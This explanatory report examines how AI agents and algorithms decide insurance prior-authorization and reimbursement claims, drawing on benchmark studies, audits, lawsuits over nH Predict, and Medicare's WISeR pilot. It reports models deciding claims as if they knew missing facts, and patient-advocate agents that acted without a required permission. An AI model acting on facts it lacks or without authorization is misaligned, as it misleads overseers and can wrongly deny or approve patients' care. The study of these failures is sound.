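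Software can do this step reliably as long as it can mark each row "met", "not met" or "unknown". A program with only the first two values will either count the missing examination as "not met" and deny the sleep study, or skip the row and approve the study.

### What software can take over

Besides doing the roll-up, software can compare 14 with 10 and check that 18 months is longer than 30 days. In the kidney audit, it can find the lowest creatinine value from 3 to 12 months before admission, so the agent can't pick 1.1 over 0.9. It can also count 48 hours from the scan.

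Someone still has to decide what the notes mean. For example, a note from six weeks ago might report two weeks of snoring. If the snoring continued, it has now lasted 56 days, but a program cannot tell from the dates whether it did. It also cannot decide whether "tired lately" counts as a documented symptom. Vague criteria such as "failed conservative treatment" need even more judgment.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built a system called MedDEx on this division of labor. A language model reads the record and fills in fixed fields, a program applies the guideline to those fields, and the model writes up the treatment plan. In one experiment on lung cancer, they gave a model and the program the same patient facts and the correct cancer stage. Each had to pick which of nine treatment scenarios applied. Lu and colleagues compared the choices with the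 scenario implied by the treatment plans that clinicians had written. Each row for the model adds something to the row above it:

| Who chose the scenario | Exact scenario | Right broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Model, given a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 54.4% |
| Plus the guideline's rules for each scenario | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 94.2% |
| Plus nine worked examples | 35.4% | 93.3% |
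| Plus a majority vote over five attempts | 36.1% | 93.3% |
| Program | 79.9% | 94.2% |

This is close to a substitution test. Supplying the rules raised the model's score by 21 points, so part of the problem was not having them. Given both the rules and the facts, the model still scored 20 points below the program. With step-by-step reasoning, it chose the right broad group as often as the program did, but then often chose the wrong scenario within that group. Most of the gap came from patients whose cancer had spread. For these patients, the program matched the clinicians 86.8% of the time, while the model's best result was 52.1%.

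Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Commercial agents use far larger models, for which the gap may be much narrower. They identified the clinicians' scenarios by searching the clinicians' plans for keywords, which will have mislabeled some. A better choice of scenario improved the final plans only modestly. Agreement with the clinicians' treatment plans fell by 4.7 points when the model, rather than the program, chose the scenario.

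The program also depends on what the model gives it. In a separate test where the model also had to work out the stage, the program picked the right scenario 67.0% of the time from structured fields, but only 24.7% of the time from a free-text description and the model's own guess at the stage. Moving the staging calculation into code removed calculation errors but not errors in reading the record, and it raised the share of exactly correct stages from 8.1% to 26.9%.

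### Writing policies as code

Hospitals and insurers have turned rules into code for decades. The current standard is Clinical Quality Language (CQL), which has one form that people can read and another that computers run. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* notes that CQL is used in CMS's national quality programs and in HEDIS, a set of measures for comparing health plans. A CQL rule runs on patient records stored in a common format, and a companion standard lets a hospital's record system call the rule at a set point, such as when a doctor orders a scan.

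Writing the rules is slow because experts have to turn exclusions written in ordinary prose into strict logic and match every term to a standard code. CAREPATH, a European-style care-planning effort, needed specialists to help write 296 rules, according to *PathWISE* (2026). CQL also cannot express everything in guidelines.

Researchers have therefore started asking language models to do the translation. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 turned British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into logical rules. Correct translations can look different from one another, so instead of comparing the output with a reference answer, reviewers checked whether each rule's conditions and conclusion matched the guideline's conditions and recommendation. In *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025), models translated a health insurer's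 infertility coverage into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and the researchers ran test claims through the resulting code.

*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) has the most informative results for insurers. The task was to decide whether a plan covers a type of procedure, which is simpler than deciding whether a particular patient qualifies. For each of seven plans, GPT-4.1 wrote rules from passages that a specially trained search tool had selected, and a program applied the rules to 814 procedure codes.

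| Method | Accuracy | Cost of running 11,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 reads the whole plan document | 82% | $38,720 |
| GPT-4.1 reads the selected passages | 92% | $9,680 |
| Program applies rules that GPT-4.1 wrote from selected passages | 87% | $22 |

The model beat the rules by five points when both had the benefit of the search tool. Pokharel and colleagues emphasize that the rules beat the model reading the whole document, but in that comparison only the rules had the benefit of search. The rules' advantage was cost. The accuracy scores also need some caution, since together with the F1 scores they suggest that at least three-quarters of the codes were covered, so a program that always answered "covered" would have done fairly well.

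Code thus beat the model by 20 points in one study and lost by five in the other. The quality of the translation probably explains much of the difference. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft their code, then checked its structure, ran test patients through it and reviewed it by hand. Pokharel and colleagues wanted to avoid that manual work. In 73.5% of their system's errors, a rule fired but had the wrong logic, often because GPT-4.1 had left out a condition that came late in a long list. In the other 26.5%, no rule fired. Those errors are less dangerous because the program can pass such cases to a person.

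### Testing a translated rule

A program that leaves a condition out of a rule repeats that misreading for every patient. An agent that rereads the policy for each patient might take "or" as "and" one time in fifty, while a program with that mistake gets every case affected by it wrong until somebody notices. But a single well-chosen test patient can expose the program's mistake, and the insurer can then fix it and rerun every past case. The agent's occasional slips are scattered among thousands of correct decisions, so finding them means reviewing the decisions one by one.

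The best test patients sit just on either side of a threshold or trigger exactly one exception. For the kidney audit, a short set might look like this, with at least two readings in the 48 hours unless the row gives a different number:

| Test patient | Correct answer | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline 0.9, peak 1.19 | No | Threshold set too low |
| Baseline 0.9, peak 1.20 | Yes | "More than 0.3" instead of "at least 0.3" |
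| Baseline 0.4, peak 0.65 | Yes | The 1.5-times condition left out |
| Normal readings, then a high one at 49 hours | No | Time window ignored |
| On long-term dialysis, peak 1.25 | Medically ambiguous | Dialysis exception left out |
| One normal reading only | Lack of data | Two-reading requirement left out |

The second patient will expose the mistake of joining the two thresholds with "and". It can also expose a rounding error in a program whose logic is correct. Most programming languages store decimals in binary, so 1.2 minus 0.9 comes out as 0.29999999999999993, which is less than 0.3. The program would answer No for this patient but Yes for one whose creatinine rose from 1.0 to 1.3. Decimal arithmetic avoids the problem, but a programmer who never tested the exact threshold would not know about it.

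Writing tests can also reveal faults in the rule itself. χ-Bench's sleep-study case gives the sleepiness threshold as "at least 10" in the list of criteria but as "more than 10" in the patient summary. The difference does not affect a man who scored 14, but someone has to settle it before writing the expected answer for a patient who scored 10.

The kidney audit has a similar gap. No verdict covers a patient with stage 4 kidney disease who is not on dialysis and has a stable baseline and two normal readings after the scan. Chatrath and colleagues' criteria rule out Yes because creatinine did not rise and No because of the stage 4 disease, and neither of the indeterminate verdicts applies. An agent would simply pick a verdict, but a person writing a test for this case has to decide what the answer should be.

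A small set of tests can cover the most likely translation errors, even though nine criteria that can each be met, not met or unknown have 19,683 possible combinations. Under an "all" rule, 19 tests are enough: one patient who meets every criterion, nine who each fail a different criterion and meet the rest, and nine who each have a different criterion unknown and meet the rest. If the translator left out a criterion, the patient who fails only that one will wrongly pass. Thresholds and exceptions need extra tests.

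Someone who has read the policy but not the code should write the expected answers. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may misread "or" as "and" in both, and the tests will pass despite the error. Whenever the policy changes, the insurer should also update the affected answers and rerun the whole set. A test written for Medicare's earlier lung-screening criteria, for example, would pass code that wrongly denies people who now qualify.

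### Cancer-drug claims in South Korea

Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, tested how models handle criteria when information is missing. South Korea's national insurer reviews claims after treatment and can refuse to pay the hospital for cancer drugs, and expensive ones cost roughly $2,200 to $4,400 per cycle. For each of 74 drug regimens for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer, the researchers wrote three patient cases: one eligible, one that failed one or two conditions, and one with one or two necessary facts missing. In one case of the last type, a claim for the drug topotecan for a woman with recurrent cervical cancer omits whether she has had the earlier treatment the rule requires.

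Six models received the official guideline and the patient's details as a short list, so there was no record to search. They got 77.9% to 88.7% of the 222 cases right. They recognized at least 86.5% of the eligible patients and of the ineligible ones, but only 44.6% to 70.3% of those with missing facts. They approved nearly all the other patients with missing facts.

Seo and colleagues sorted the 235 errors by the kind of reasoning mistake. In 83.4%, the model filled a gap, deciding the case as if it knew a missing fact. In another 8.5%, it misapplied a criterion, and in 8.1% it deferred when it had enough information to decide. Gap-filling errors were so common partly because a third of the test cases lacked information. If only one claim in ten lacked information, the same error rates would produce about 4.4 gap-filling errors per 100 claims and 4.0 errors of the other two kinds combined.

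Many gap-filling errors were probably misreadings rather than misapplications, because a model that overlooks a condition will also overlook missing evidence for it. The Korean guideline lists the same regimen under several headings, such as palliative or maintenance treatment, and reimbursement covers each regimen only for the purposes it is listed under. In the largest group of gap-filling errors, models ignored the heading. Most models also missed a requirement, found only in a footnote, that certain immune drugs come from hospitals with qualified specialists.

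A table with one row per criterion would show whether the model misread the guideline or misapplied it. If the footnote has no row, the model misread the guideline, and if the row is marked "met" but its evidence column is empty, the model misjudged the case. The study's models gave only a decision and a one-sentence reason, which often isn't enough to tell which error occurred.

Converting the guideline from PDF to structured text lowered every model's accuracy, by more than ten points for the two Claude models, probably because the conversion lost some of the heading structure. Anyone who divides a policy into rows should therefore work from the original layout and copy each heading and footnote into the rows it applies to.

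### Remedies that did little

Seo and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the guideline's structure and told the models to check every condition step by step. It made no significant difference for any of the six models. Asking a model to be systematic seems less effective than making it fill in fixed rows that software then combines, although the study did not test the fixed-row method.

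More reasoning did not help in CliniCARE-Bench either. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's effort produced 72% more text but only one more correct case out of 148, a gain of 0.7 points. A test of one model on one set of cases cannot rule out a modest benefit, but this result gives a buyer little reason to pay for the extra text.

Another popular idea is to run the agent several times and take the majority verdict. This works when errors are random, because the agent rarely makes the same random error twice. In CliniCARE-Bench's repeated runs, though, all three attempts gave the same wrong verdict in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases, and a vote cannot fix those. Calculations from the published figures, counting a three-way split as wrong, show that voting would have changed overall accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.4 points while requiring three times as many runs.

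Worked examples brought no consistent gain in χ-Bench, and adding nine of them in the lung-cancer experiment cut the model's score by 23 points. The model may have copied the example patient who looked most similar instead of checking the conditions, but Lu and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

These remedies all require more of the same kind of judgment. The instruction that halved misapplications in Wang's poker study was more specific because it named the error and told the model not to make it. A team that has labeled its agent's mistakes can write that kind of instruction and easily test it on the cases the agent got wrong, but it also needs to check that the instruction hasn't caused errors in cases the agent used to get right.

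### Deferral and clinician review

A written deferral rule alone does not ensure that models defer. Seo and colleagues' prompt defined "undeterminable" precisely, but the models still approved 28% to 50% of the claims that met this definition. The agents in CliniCARE-Bench also gave definite verdicts on many cases they should have deferred.

Having software decide when to defer, instead of the model, should help. The model marks each row, and the software defers whenever the unknown rows could change the result. The software can also reject any "met" without a dated source, which would stop the topotecan claim because the patient's details contain no earlier treatment to cite. This still relies on the model to report that it found nothing, and on someone having listed the right rows. Seo and colleagues say that combining a model with a rule engine still needs to be tested on claims with missing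 information.

Whoever lists the rows also has to decide how to interpret missing information in the record. To a doctor, a chart that doesn't mention earlier chemotherapy suggests that the patient has not had any, but to an insurer's reviewer it may mean only that the clinic did not send the information. Seo and colleagues used the insurer's interpretation throughout. Hospital auditors might reasonably use the doctor's for some criteria, but they should record that choice in the table.

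Software cannot detect every doubtful case from the rows, because a model can be confidently wrong about what a note means. Repeated runs can help find these cases, and are more useful for this than for choosing a verdict by majority vote. When all three of a system's attempts in CliniCARE-Bench agreed, the verdict was right 70% to 82% of the time, depending on the system. When they disagreed, the majority verdict was right only 35% to 56% of the time. (Both ranges are calculated from the published rates for that deferral-heavy set.) Sending the split cases to a clinician would focus review where the agent is least accurate, but would still miss the 18% to 30% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong.

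Disagreement between different models may be a better sign of error. When clinicians checked a sample of CliniCARE-Bench's answer key, which was built from three models' answers, they agreed with it on all 46 cases where the models were unanimous but on only 18 of the 24 where the models split two to one. With only 46 unanimous cases checked, the error rate for such cases could still be as high as about 8%, and the clinicians relied solely on the models' reports.

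The models gave different verdicts on about a quarter of all the cases, so a hospital that sent every disagreement to a clinician would have people review roughly a quarter of its decisions. The reviewer should see the minority report as well as the majority's, because in all six cases where the clinician rejected the majority verdict, the clinician chose the minority verdict.

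## What each error does to patients, and how appeals and regulation catch it

Suppose an insurer's agent misreads Medicare's lung-screening policy as covering only current smokers. If that misreading is built into its instructions or code, the agent will refuse the 66-year-old who quit in 2014 and every other recent quitter, and refuse them again when their doctors resubmit. But the mistake is easy to prove, because the denial letter gives "not a current smoker" as the reason and anyone can check that the policy also covers people who quit within the last 15 years.

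Now suppose the agent reads the policy correctly but credits the man with 15 pack-years, based on an old note that mentions half a pack a day. The letter quotes the right threshold and gives a plausible number, so only someone who knows his history or searches his chart will notice the error. The next patient will probably get the right answer, since the agent read the policy correctly.

Either error can also produce a wrong approval. An agent might read that a patient has been coughing up blood, still classify him as symptom-free, and approve a routine screening scan when he needs urgent tests. Other wrong approvals mostly cost the payer money. Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*, reports on a suit alleging improper claim approvals in self-insured plans, where the employer pays the claims and the insurer runs the plan. Misread policies,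 misjudged cases or ordinary billing errors could all cause such approvals.

### An audit of 10,000 requests

Suppose two insurers each decide 10,000 requests. The first insurer's agent misreads one exception, which applies to 3% of requests, and gets all of those requests wrong. The second insurer's agent reads every rule correctly but misapplies one in 3% of requests, scattered at random. Each insurer audits 100 random decisions, and the auditors recognize every error they see.

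| | Misread exception | Scattered misapplications |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in 10,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions expected in the audit | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that the audit includes at least one | 95% | 95% |
| Average position of the first one found | 33rd | 33rd |
| Wrong decisions the insurer can then correct without a wider review | 300 | About 3 |

The audit detects both problems equally fast, because a random sample's chance of including an error depends on how many errors there are, whatever their cause. Once the auditors have traced an error to the misread exception, the insurer can pull every request that involved it and decide those again. But finding a scattered misapplication doesn't help identify other affected patients, so finding the remaining 297 or so errors means reviewing the other 9,900 decisions.

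A misreading also produces a pattern of errors. If an audit finds three errors and all three involve the same exception, which applies to 3% of requests, chance is an unlikely explanation. Three errors scattered at random would all involve that exception only about once in 37,000 times. But any three patients have something in common, so the auditors should still check the policy's wording before concluding that it caused the errors.

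The assumption that auditors recognize every error overstates how likely the insurer with scattered misapplications is to find them. Auditors who had the policy and the agent's reports, but not the patients' charts, could still spot the misread exception, but they might notice only one misapplication in three. The audit would then have a 63% chance of revealing at least one, and the insurer would need to check about 300 decisions to raise that chance back to 95%.

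Random audits are bad at finding misreadings of rare exceptions. If the exception applied to 0.3% of requests, 30 patients would get wrong decisions, and the audit would have only a 26% chance of including at least one of them. A test patient written for that exception, like those used to check policies converted to code, would expose the mistake before it affected any patients.

Real misapplications are probably less scattered than this. In CliniCARE-Bench, agents often gave the same wrong verdict on the same case three times in a row, so an agent may well misjudge one kind of patient consistently. Those errors would cluster too, but comparing the letter with the policy would not reveal them.

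### Why reversal rates do not measure error rates

Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF. In 2023, they denied 3.2 million requests, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

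About 384,000 denials were appealed and about 307,000 of those, or 80%, were reversed. The reversal rate alone can't show what share of all denials were wrong. Assuming every reversal corrected a real error, that share could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

Doctors are more likely to appeal denials that look winnable, which pushes the reversal rate above the true error rate. But many patients with strong cases never appeal. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) cites research showing that people in households earning less than $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial.

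Not every reversal corrects an error. If a clinic leaves the record of a patient's physical therapy out of its original request and sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse the request and to approve it later, though deferring the first decision might have been better. Appeals also reveal almost no wrong approvals.

A reversal normally helps one patient, even when the cause is a misreading that affects hundreds. An insurer could learn much more from its appeals by recording which criterion each reversal concerned. Twenty reversals on the same exception would be a good reason to reread the policy, while reversals spread across different criteria would point toward misapplication or missing documents.

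This depends on denial letters that give a specific reason, as federal rules require, because "not medically necessary" could result from either error. From January 1, 2027, insurers must also be able to exchange prior-authorization requests and decisions electronically. But Heath (2026) reports in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* that most are struggling to connect their IT systems in time.

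Agents might also help patients contest decisions. Vasudevan and colleagues tested 14 models as patient advocates in 47 simulations, based on real cases, that involved dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. The agents achieved everything required in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those they broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. When two of the models received a verified route through each case, their success rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. Working out whom to contact and in what order was evidently harder for them than carrying out the steps. If such agents made appeals easier, more of the denials that now go unchallenged would be reviewed.

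### Rules about the individual patient

A federal rule that took effect in January 2024 covers both errors, though it does not use these terms. Medicare Advantage insurers must follow Medicare's coverage criteria, and may use their own only where Medicare's are not fully established. This requirement addresses misreading, because an agent that read "or" as "and" in a criterion would in effect be applying a stricter one than Medicare's. Insurers must also base decisions on the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, a requirement that applies to misapplication. In February 2024 guidance, CMS said that an algorithm may assist with a decision, but that basing the decision on a larger data set instead of the individual patient's circumstances would break the rule.

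California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, mainly addresses misapplication. It applies to state-regulated health plans that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" in utilization review, so it covers both language models and older programs. The tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Only a physician or another qualified, licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The law also requires periodic reviews of the tool's performance, which could uncover a misreading if the reviewers compare the tool's decisions with the policy.

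A clinician who has the chart can catch a wrong pack-year count, but could easily approve a misreading of the policy if the screen shows only the agent's summary of it. To catch both errors, the reviewer needs the policy's own wording next to the evidence.

The case for reviewing care before paying for it is that some care is wasteful or harmful and reviewers can steer patients to a better setting. In the 2023 rule that set the individual-circumstances requirement, CMS called such reviews "an important means to coordinate care" and reduce inappropriate use. UnitedHealth quotes this passage in its defense of nH Predict.

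### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

nH Predict is an older kind of algorithm, not a language model. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a suit alleging that the company used nH Predict to deny care.

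Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. A forecast that similar patients went home after 19 days does not show whether this patient still needs that care. If the allegations are true, the error is closest to misapplication, because a statistic about other people replaced a judgment about the patient, which could happen even if everyone read Medicare's criteria correctly.

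UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool helps staff plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care or safety equipment in time. The company says care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it, and that only physicians deny it, after reviewing the individual patient and without relying on nH Predict. It acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay. A forecast could therefore influence when staff consider ending coverage, even if a physician makes the decision independently. Potter also reports that in 2023 the subsidiary that runs the tool aimed to keep stays within 1% of its projections.

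The court has not decided what part the tool played in denials, and it may never decide whether those denials were medically right. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), federal law displaced several of the claims. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The March order requires the company to hand over documents about the tool's design and purpose, but not its data, rules or source code.

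The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the subsidiary and its tool. The increase could reflect more wrong denials or more denials of care that did not meet the criteria. The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict is, as Potter explains, the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients, 20 would appeal and 18 would win, but we could infer very little from this about the other 9,980.

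Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may slip. In its *Minute Entry* (2026) for September 1, the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer, gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told both sides to propose extensions to other deadlines.

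Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict. Cigna faces one over PxDx, another older program, which allegedly let the insurer's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. At that speed a doctor could hardly have applied any rule to a patient's record, so this complaint also concerns the application step.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Some tools used in WISeR, a pilot that began in traditional Medicare in January 2026, more closely resemble the agents tested in benchmarks. The pilot requires prior authorization for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS encourages the six companies that review requests to use AI, but their tools differ. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* reports that Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, uses generative AI and describes agents that summarize records and compare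 them with clinical guidelines. Such a system could misread a guideline or misapply it to a patient's record.

CMS argues that the pilot targets services prone to fraud, waste or low value, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the agency cited an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is wasted. Private Medicare Advantage plans already use AI to speed up reviews and detect fraud, and CMS wants to test whether traditional Medicare can benefit too.

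The pay arrangement is more controversial because contractors receive a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, so a wrong denial can earn them money. CMS tries to counter this by requiring a licensed clinician to review every denial and by letting doctors resubmit without limit. A contractor also loses its payment for a case if an appeal succeeds, but that penalty works only when somebody appeals, so audits are important. According to a WISeR FAQ published by Warren County, New Jersey, CMS checks contractors' decisions against Medicare's coverage criteria, cuts their pay for inaccuracy and can remove those with high error rates. The clinician's review is better suited to catching misapplication, while an audit against the criteria can also catch misreading.

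So far the public evidence is mostly about delays. In letters sent between January and March, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for an initial decision was three days. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. In the same period, CMS asked Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the program's guidance. Either a misreading or a consistent misapplication would produce a pattern like that, and the letters don't show which occurred.

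Doctors and patients have been harsher, with some calling the trial "horrendous" in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Cohen wrote it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which sued for the program's records. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that had once been completed in about two weeks. Such a delay can harm a patient even if the eventual decision is correct.

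The pilot has reduced the use of the targeted services. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% in the first six months, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so prior authorization is the likely cause. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

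The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was needed. The fall in care may combine correct denials, wrong denials and requests that doctors never made because of the paperwork. Separating them would require a clinical review of a random sample of decisions, including approvals, and a way to find patients whose doctors never requested care.

The WISeR pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but Congress could stop it sooner. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill containing the ban stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that leaves the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try again to end it in the next spending bill.
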